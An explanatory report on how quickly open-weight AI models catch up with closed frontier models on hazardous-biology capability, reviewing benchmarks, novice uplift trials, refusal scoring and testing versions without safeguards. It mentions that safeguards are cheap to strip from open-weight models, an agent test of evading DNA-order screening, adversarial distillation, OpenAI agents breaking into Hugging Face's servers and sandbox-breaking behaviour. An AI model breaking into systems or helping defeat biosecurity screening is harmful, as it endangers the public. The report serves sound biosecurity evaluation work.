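# How open-weight AI models catch up with frontier systems on dangerous biology, and what distillation contributes

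## What the gap is and why biology is measured separately

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or a paid interface. The best known of these closed models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Other companies release open-weight models, posting the weights online for anyone to download and run. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

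The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and people usually measure the gap in months. On most subjects, the gap matters mainly to the companies and governments competing over AI. On the biology of dangerous pathogens, it also matters for security, because it is roughly how long one company controls a capability before that capability appears in a model nobody controls.

### What publishing the weights changes

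Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, train it further on their own data and pass copies on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties of downloadable models: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor use. Zhang acknowledges that access is a spectrum, running from models that a company keeps to itself, through paid interfaces and gated releases, to publication of weights, data and code together. The line between closed and open-weight models falls where strangers can download the weights, because the developer's control ends there.

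There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points to start-ups, teachers and governments that would otherwise have no access to such tools, and to independent researchers, who need the weights to study a model directly. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used open-weight models when investigating a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. It did so because the safety filters on Claude Opus and Claude Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

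The drawback is that nobody can take back an open-weight release. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies stay on other people's disks. Closed models can be withdrawn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* recounts how, in June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was worried about what they could do. The limits on Fable 5 were lifted after Anthropic added classifiers (smaller models that screen requests) to block more cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5 returned for a smaller group of users. This was possible because a single operator could cut off access, make changes and then restore it.

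Built-in safeguards offer little protection after that point. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, said in an October 2026 interview that her team had found removing them from open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". A refusal from an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about what a determined user could get out of it, so evaluations should measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

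OpenAI accepted this reasoning when it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable in biology as they could make it, then compared it with other models. The trained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its own danger threshold for biology.

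### What developers count as dangerous

Developers define hazardous biological capability by whom a model helps and what it helps them do. At the lower level, a model gives real assistance to someone with a basic technical background who wants to produce a known biological threat. At the higher level, it helps experts create a novel one. Anthropic calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report accompanying the release), Anthropic describes CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent, which it regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. OpenAI's equivalents, "High" and "Critical", divide at roughly the same place.

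In the middle of 2025, closed models reached the lower level, or came close enough that their developers stopped denying it. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter than those any earlier Claude model had needed. As gentic.news points out, Anthropic was still uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first system OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, also as a precaution. A gap measured from either date therefore starts from a precaution rather than a demonstration that a novice could do something dangerous with the model.

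Judgements about the higher level have since become difficult. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to company policy, so judgements from different months may not use exactly the same threshold.

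In the latest determination, from November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger CB-2 either. This places Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, between the two thresholds, since its predecessor was already at CB-1 and the newer Mythos was still short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the evidence. Anthropic had teams use the model to work on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideus were. Thezvi agrees with the verdict but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed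 it. The numbers rise with each model, and at some point Anthropic will decide that they are high enough to trigger CB-2.

In August, Guerra told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds had not been crossed. She also stresses that information is one small step in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it, so a lag of some months on a test does not translate into the same lag before an attack.

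Most developers of open-weight models supply no comparable evidence of when their models crossed the same thresholds, so the gap can't be calculated simply by subtracting dates. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they had proposed for weights that anyone can modify. One family met all four, and most met none. Evidence on open-weight models therefore has to come largely from outside testers.

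### Capability, safeguards and what stays in the laboratory

When someone claims that open-weight models are catching up, they could mean in capability, in safeguards, or in the gap between the models a laboratory has and the ones it sells. These are less closely related than one might expect.

The capability gap is the difference between what open-weight and frontier models can do when refusals are removed. An estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind should describe this gap.

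The safeguards gap is the difference in what the models will do for an ordinary user. Anthropic's November releases show that this gap can be large even when the capability gap is zero. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who tested Fable on hazardous biology without knowing this would partly be measuring the filters and Opus 5.

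Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A user with a dangerous question may well get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that the open-weight model has caught up.

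The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured from when a capability first existed inside a company or from when it was released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that, according to thezvi, was stronger at AI research than the version customers received. Anthropic's own capability chart included an "internal model" that it had not released. Even the release date can be ambiguous. The original Mythos went to selected organisations in April 2026, and the public got comparable abilities with Fable two months later. An open-weight model that matched them in December would be eight months behind the first release, six months behind the second, and further behind the unknown date when Anthropic first had the capability internally. The public date seems better for judging when outsiders could misuse a capability, while the internal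 date would be better for forecasting how quickly others can reproduce it. However, companies do not publish the internal date.

### The leading models in December 2026

Rankings of general ability show which models lead, but not how capable they are in biology. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index, and released a new version in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives two scores from the end of November. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives the scores for DeepSeek and GLM.

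| Model | Developer | Access | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 (November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 (October) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 (October) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight, with full weights due by 4 November | 46 (October), 47 (November) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 32 (October) |
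| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | Open-weight | 32 (October) |

Several newer closed models also belong on the list. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports the Arena rankings for the last full week of November, which are based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in the separate web development ranking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 22nd place. Arena votes measure which answers people like, so they are a poor guide to expertise.

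The October figures show how much a general gap can depend on the choice of tests and on which models count as open-weight. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. 杨 attributes this to the index replacing public questions with private ones and giving more weight to long practical tasks. Perhaps open-weight developers had tuned their models to the public questions, or perhaps their models are worse at long tasks; the index results are consistent with either explanation. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models that people could download that week, the best was 26 points behind the best closed model.

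Estimates of the lag in months also vary. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer, puts the average at about three months. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and a comparison by the research institute Epoch AI that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5.

### Why biology may not follow the general lag

These figures don't necessarily apply to hazardous biology. None of the nine tests in the index concentrates on it, and when Guerra's team at RAND tested open-weight models with biosecurity in mind, it found them "quite comparable" to frontier models. There are also reasons to expect the gap in biology to be different.

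One reason the lag in biology can differ from the general lag is that developers can filter the training data. A company that removes papers on dangerous pathogens before training may produce a model that is excellent at coding but weak in virology. If only open-weight developers did this, the lag in biology would be longer than the general lag, and if only closed developers did it, the lag would be shorter.

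Refusals affect test scores, and they can also limit what a model learns through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Distilling a closed model without its developer's permission is called adversarial distillation, and Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale. If the teacher refuses virology questions, the student gets no virology answers from it. Distillation could therefore explain much of how open-weight models catch up in programming but much less of how they catch up in hazardous biology, unless the general reasoning a student learns turns out to be most of what it needs.

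Finally, much laboratory skill never gets written down. People learn what a healthy cell culture looks like, or why a procedure keeps going wrong, from colleagues and failed attempts. Models that learn mostly from text may pick up little of this, however good they become at mathematics. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting practical virology work, is an attempt to test this kind of knowledge. But RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio analysed transcripts from a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with AI help, and according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that unwritten skill was not the only barrier. General progress in AI tends to reduce plain mistakes, and to that extent biology could follow the general trend.

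## Choosing tests of hazardous biology

The choice of test can change by months the estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology, and so whether biology seems to follow the general trend. Ideally, the best models would still score differently on the test, and a higher score would mean more help to someone doing dangerous work. No existing test clearly meets both conditions.

### Questions about facts and laboratory problems

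The simplest test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a 2024 benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover background knowledge for hazardous work. Anyone can download the questions, run them on an open-weight model and have a program mark the answers. But a person can know a lot of virology and still lack laboratory skills, and the best models now score near the ceiling.

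VCT is harder and more practical. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions to the test, drawn from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

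For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas where they considered themselves strongest. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The marking scheme helps explain the experts' low score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that each question presents between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out exactly the true ones. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, will get the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). At 85% per statement, the figure is 44%. Those results are close to the scores of the experts and o3 respectively, so a doubling on VCT may come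 from a fairly modest improvement in judging single statements.

The answers are the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks that models are good at identifying expert consensus because their training text contains so much of it, and that individual experts were worse at this than it had expected.

SecureBio modelled two more tests on VCT, both text only. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with a few human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. VCT falls somewhere between the two. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of VCT and points out that the test doesn't measure hazardousness as such, since virologists use all of its techniques daily for beneficial research.

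HPCT is therefore the closest of the three to the capability that matters for security. Comparing a model's HPCT and MBCT scores also gives a rough check on data filtering. If the developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens before training, the model should do noticeably worse on HPCT than expected from its MBCT score.

World Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, including experimental design and reasoning about unusual biological mechanisms. The model writes a free-form answer, which graders check against a list of things it must and must not contain. The test is more relevant to the higher danger threshold, which concerns help for people who are already experts, than VCT and similar tests, which mostly assess whether a model could stand in for an experienced colleague.

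In April 2026, SecureBio ran all four tests on a checkpoint (a version saved during development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biology filters on its interface switched off. The table's expert averages for MBCT and HPCT come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Test | Subject | Answer format | Expert average | GPT-5.5 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting practical virology | Pick all true statements, often with an image | 22.1% | 52.0% |
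| MBCT | Routine molecular biology methods | Pick all true statements | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| HPCT | Work with high-concern human pathogens | Pick all true statements | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that few specialists have | Written answer | – | 53.2% |

The checkpoint did better on HPCT than on MBCT, although experts find the two about equally hard, so the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI had kept knowledge of dangerous pathogens out of the model. On VCT, the checkpoint outscored every expert who had taken the test.

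### Tasks with software tools

A model can answer questions about a method without being able to carry it out. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) tries to measure whether a model can do the work, by giving it software tools and a task to finish. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three of these tasks. In one, the model designs pieces of DNA that fit together and that a supplier could manufacture. Another tests whether the model could get a design past the safety screening that suppliers apply to orders. In the third, the model writes a program for a laboratory robot.

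Every model that SecureBio tested did better than the median human expert on all three jobs. The experts were biologists with PhDs and at least two years of coding experience. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the DNA design job, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot job. The models were weaker on the screening job, which has no published method to follow, and the humans came closest to them on that job.

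Coding complicates the comparison, because all three jobs involve it and the biologists fell behind most consistently on it. SecureBio suggests that the screening job may be the most relevant to biosecurity for this reason. A model that beats a biologist on the other two jobs may simply be a better programmer.

SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, follows a protein design project through nine tasks. The model has to plan the work, find and prepare data, choose and run specialised design programs, and pick the most promising results. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that design programs can propose biology that doesn't exist in nature but are hard to use without training. The article's author, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to interpret the output of one. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that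 people will soon ask an AI agent to operate these programs for them, and ABLE tests how well agents can do that. So far it has yielded limited evidence on GPT-5.5, because the checkpoint refused most of the tasks so often that few answers were left to score.

### How saturation hides a gap

A test saturates when the best models score so high that it can no longer measure further improvement. Justen's 2025 study tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, some of which were closer to saturation than others. Over three years, the top score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold. Top scores more than doubled on two parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Models had little room left to improve on WMDP-Bio, on a set of questions about medical research papers, and on the biology part of a general knowledge exam.

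Saturation shrinks the score gap whether or not the weaker model has caught up. If the best closed model scores 88% on a saturated test and the best open-weight model scores 86%, the two-point gap could come from a few ambiguous questions. The lag in months becomes unreliable too, since closed models may have scored between 85% and 88% for two years. The same open-weight score could then give a lag of one month or twenty, depending on which closed model happened to reach 86% first.

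To compare how much room different tests have left, Justen rescaled the scores so that the expert average counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

(model score − expert score) ÷ (1 − expert score)

On this scale, o3's full VCT score is 0.28 and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's is 0.38. VCT seems to leave plenty of room for higher scores if a perfect score is possible, but it may not be. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and some of the experts' answers could be wrong.

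Progress on VCT has also slowed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The best score rose by 10 points in the six months up to o3, then by only 8 points in the following year. Models may have been improving more slowly at virology, or the practical ceiling may be well below 100%. If the ceiling is the reason, open-weight models will close the gap on VCT over the next year or so without unusual progress.

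World Class Bio already has a version of this problem. When SecureBio left out the questions that models had refused, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, both above the newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint's score. The two older models had each refused about 16% of the questions and the checkpoint about 5%, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, frontier scores on this test changed little across several releases, which gave other models time to catch up.

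HPCT scores can also be close together. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results for 13 models, all between 48.3% and 61% and far above the experts' scores. Beam scored highest, at 61%, but SecureBio had measured a higher score for GPT-5.5 seven months earlier. The comparison either left out the strongest closed models or used a different set-up, and a gap calculated from those 13 models alone would be too small.

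### Public and private questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, and a developer who wants a good score can train on similar questions. The same problem arises with human participants. Zhang and colleagues gave people questions from eight benchmarks, two of them public, and a few participants found the exact questions from those two online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the public tests and asked participants not to look at the answers on the other, but that request wouldn't work for a model that had already seen the answers in training.

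If open-weight developers train on public tests more than closed developers do, those tests will make the gap between their models look too small. The wider gap on the new Artificial Analysis index fits this explanation, though private questions were not the only change to that index.

For hazardous biology, private questions seem clearly better, but they have some drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors, and they may not notice when a test changes. In August 2025 OpenAI described World Class Bio as having 70 questions, and by April 2026 it had 96. A closed model's score on the earlier version and an open-weight model's score on the later one would be results from two different tests.

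### Text and images

More than two thirds of VCT's questions include an image, so a text-only model can attempt only 101 of the 322. Marking it wrong on the rest would produce a very large gap between it and models that accept images, and most of that gap would reflect its inability to process images. The usual solution is to give every model only the text-only questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did this when comparing a coding model with other open models. The coding model scored no higher than the others and roughly matched human experts.

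This makes the comparison fairer but less precise. For a score of around 50% on 101 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is up to 5 percentage points, compared with a little under 3 on the full 322. At the pace of improvement between o3 and GPT-5.5, 5 points is about seven months of progress, which is as long as many estimates of the lag. Giving both models the same questions cancels out part of this error. Repeating the test averages out random variation between runs, but it can't make up for having few questions.

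Readers also have to check which version of a test a score refers to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam 52% on VCT, tied for third place with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes from one of the leading open-weight developers. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April on the full test, which includes images. The models in the Beam report seem to have answered only the text-only questions, because the report compares their scores with the experts' 21.1% on those questions. The equal scores may therefore not mean that DeepSeek caught up with that GPT-5.5 checkpoint in seven months or less.

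Leaving the images out also removes part of the skill. Virologists judge the health of their cells by looking at them, and a model that can't see a photograph can't help with this. Poor vision should count against a model if the aim is to measure what a user could get from the best open-weight model, but not if the aim is to measure whether knowledge of virology has spread. It therefore makes sense to report scores with and without images separately. For comparisons that include text-only models, the best available combination is probably HPCT, MBCT and the text-only part of VCT, because all three avoid the problem of images.

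### Questions or tasks

Agent tasks are closer to what a user would want done, and they probably make the gap between open-weight and frontier models look larger. They require biology, coding and the ability to work through many steps, and open-weight models may be behind on any of these. Even the frontier GPT-5.5 checkpoint, which reasoned well about the biology in ABC-Bench, sometimes lost marks for indentation errors in its programs.

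Agent scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In June 2025, SecureBio tested the robot job in a real laboratory by having a model write programs for the robot. A human assistant passed error messages back to the model until each program ran. All three attempts succeeded, which *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes was a higher success rate than in simulation. The suggested reason is that the model often didn't check its work in the simulator, whereas the assistant made sure that errors got fixed. If an evaluator gave this kind of help to a closed model but not to an open-weight one, the help would cause most of the gap between their scores.

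As with images, the right test depends on the purpose. An agent test is better for judging what somebody could accomplish with a model, while written questions show more clearly whether biological knowledge in particular has passed from closed to open-weight models.

No single test is enough for either purpose, because open-weight models rank differently on different tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's larger open-weight model led on some biosecurity tests, but no open model was consistently ahead. An evaluator who takes the best open-weight score on each test will find a shorter lag than one who follows a single model. The first method seems more realistic, since a user can download several models and choose between them.

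### Whether scores predict help in a laboratory

All of this assumes that a model with a higher score is more useful to someone working in a laboratory. The best evidence on that comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Over eight weeks they worked without guidance on tasks that together represent the making of a virus, using harmless materials. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, and they ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced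 them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were far harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

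The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks measured. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes from the main result, with some confidence, that there was no large effect.

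This is the main evidence that tests overstate practical help. One of the models available to participants was o3, which had scored twice as high as virologists on VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the questions in tests like VCT, using the correct terms and including the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details are relevant or notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that novices may not be good at using the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty is in seeing how something is done.

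The tests also leave out other obstacles. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of developing a bioweapon is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations cover. The trial did not include acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, so it was easier than a real attempt in that respect.

A trial on computers gave a much more alarming result. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on biology problems from eight benchmarks, including VCT, HPCT and ABC-Bench, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some of the work was with AI and some without. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a little more than threefold. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them above the experts. The one clear exception was a long virology task for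 which the researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, and AI made no significant difference there.

The two trials used models from the same period, including several of the same ones, so better models can't explain why the effect was so much larger in Zhang's computer-based trial. The main difference was the kind of work. Participants in Zhang's trial could score well by passing on the model's answer, and the models alone often did better than the people using them. On MBCT, for example, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The trial shows that novices can extract a good part of a model's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about whether they could use that information in a laboratory, where they would have to do more than copy an answer.

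*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) casts doubt on the idea that the models in the Active Site study gave good advice and the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. The team of SecureBio and RAND researchers went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then put them together by hand. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 of them succeeded, so most of them appeared to have failed at the hands-on stage.

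The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The true figure may be lower, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable in general, and those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the hands-on stage. But the models often gave wrong advice on the sort of problem that a computer should be good at, and that must account for some of the failures.

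Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. These improvements are the main argument that the Active Site result is out of date. The weaknesses Hong and colleagues describe in novices, such as asking vague questions and failing to spot errors, matter less when the model understands such questions and makes fewer errors. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst case.

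The argument is good, but so far the evidence for it concerns advice, and nobody has shown that novices with 2026 models do better in the lab. Some of the obstacles in the trial would remain even with perfect advice. Manual skill still seems a serious barrier unless more than a third of the participants who had the right pieces and the right method failed for other reasons. A new trial would probably find more benefit than the old one did, but it is hard to say how much more.

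The reanalysis gives mild support for using question tests to measure the gap. If bad advice was a large part of what held people back, then the quality of advice matters in practice, and question tests measure that quality. A lag on VCT or HPCT is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models are behind in the advice they could give. It is not an estimate of how long it will take before novices using an open-weight model can do what experts do in a laboratory.

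Trials would be a more direct way to compare open-weight and closed models, but they are slow. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so money isn't the main obstacle. But the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR is optimistic that future trials could be quicker. If the lag in biology is close to the three to seven months estimated for AI in general, though, a trial as slow as Active Site's that began the day a closed model came out would finish after open-weight models had matched it.

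## Getting comparable scores from open and closed models

Until trials get faster, evaluators have to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models from test scores. Giving both kinds of model the same questions is not enough to make their scores comparable. If one model refuses half the questions, or has a web browser the other lacks, part of the difference in score comes from how the evaluator ran the test.

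### What to do with refused questions

The problem can be large on HPCT, the test on high-concern human pathogens. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models in April 2026, Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the HPCT questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Both still scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, which refused almost nothing, because SecureBio counted only the questions each model had answered. Opus 4 also refused more than half of the MBCT questions, even though that test covers routine subject matter.

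The way an evaluator scores refusals can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose a closed model answers 65% of the questions on a test, refuses the rest, and gets 70% of its answers right. It scores 45.5% (0.65 × 0.70) if the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, and 70% if the evaluator drops the refused questions. Suppose an open-weight model answers every question and gets 55% right. It is 9.5 points ahead of the closed model if refusals count as wrong, but 15 points behind if they are dropped.

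Marking refusals as wrong counts questions a model was unwilling to answer as questions it couldn't answer. Closed models tend to refuse more biology questions than open-weight models do, so this rule usually makes the gap look smaller than it is, and can even reverse it. The refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered, avoids this problem, but it may be too high because the answered questions may be easier than the refused ones. If the closed model in the example would have got only half of the refused questions right, its true score would be 63%. With no assumption about those questions, its true score could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%. For a model that refuses 90% of a test, the range spans 90 percentage points, so Opus 4's HPCT score is close to useless for measuring a gap.

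An evaluator can also compare two models on only the questions that both answered. That makes the difficulty equal, but it leaves out the questions that the more cautious model refused as most hazardous, which matter most here.

It also isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the ABC-Bench task on getting past DNA screening, yet it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still scored points, because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Excluding such runs discards evidence of capability. SecureBio reports its ABC-Bench results both with refusals scored as zero and with refusals left out, so readers can at least see how much the choice affects the scores.

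### Testing versions without safeguards

A better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the same model. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. Another ran without the biology classifiers but kept the refusals it had learned in training. A "railfree" variant had neither kind of safeguard.

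The value of the railfree variant is clearest on Advanced Screening Evasion, which tests whether an agent can defeat the safety screening of DNA orders. The earlier GPT-6 Astra refused every request on this test even with its classifiers off, so switching them off alone would have left an evaluator with no answers to score. Its railfree version scored 72.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals were less predictable. The first variant without classifiers refused 2.1% of the screening requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which sent an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request throughout. Refusal rates measured before release may therefore differ from those of the released product.

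The capability results were mixed. The initial variant without classifiers scored about 61% on both VCT and VCT-v2, a revision that makes shortcuts to the answers harder to find. Both scores were roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's. The model improved slightly on HPCT but did worse than earlier models on MBCT and World Class Bio. Its railfree variant scored 69.8% on the screening test, a little below its predecessor. In another test, ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baseline in some cases. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology.

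The VCT result shows that if the benchmark has a practical ceiling, it is above the low fifties. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% in April, so OpenAI's score rose by about nine points in seven months, more than the best score had risen in the year before.

The four GPT-6.2 Astra variants have different safeguards, but they all score between about 59% and 62% in SecureBio's chart of refusal-corrected VCT scores. Dropping refused questions therefore seems to work reasonably well on VCT, though perhaps less well on a more hazardous test such as HPCT.

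Few evaluators can get a railfree variant, since only the developer can supply one. Those working through a public interface have to use refusal-corrected scores and should publish the refusal rate next to them. Open-weight models need the same treatment, because refusals can make their raw scores understate their capabilities too. Beam, from the American company Reflection, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

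### How far refusal varies

The best evidence on refusals comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark that measures models' willingness to answer. Biologists wrote 542 prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse from a general user and 144 harmless or borderline ones that it should answer. The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. A panel of three other models judged whether each response contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. An inaccurate answer still counted as an answer, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean a model gives useful help.

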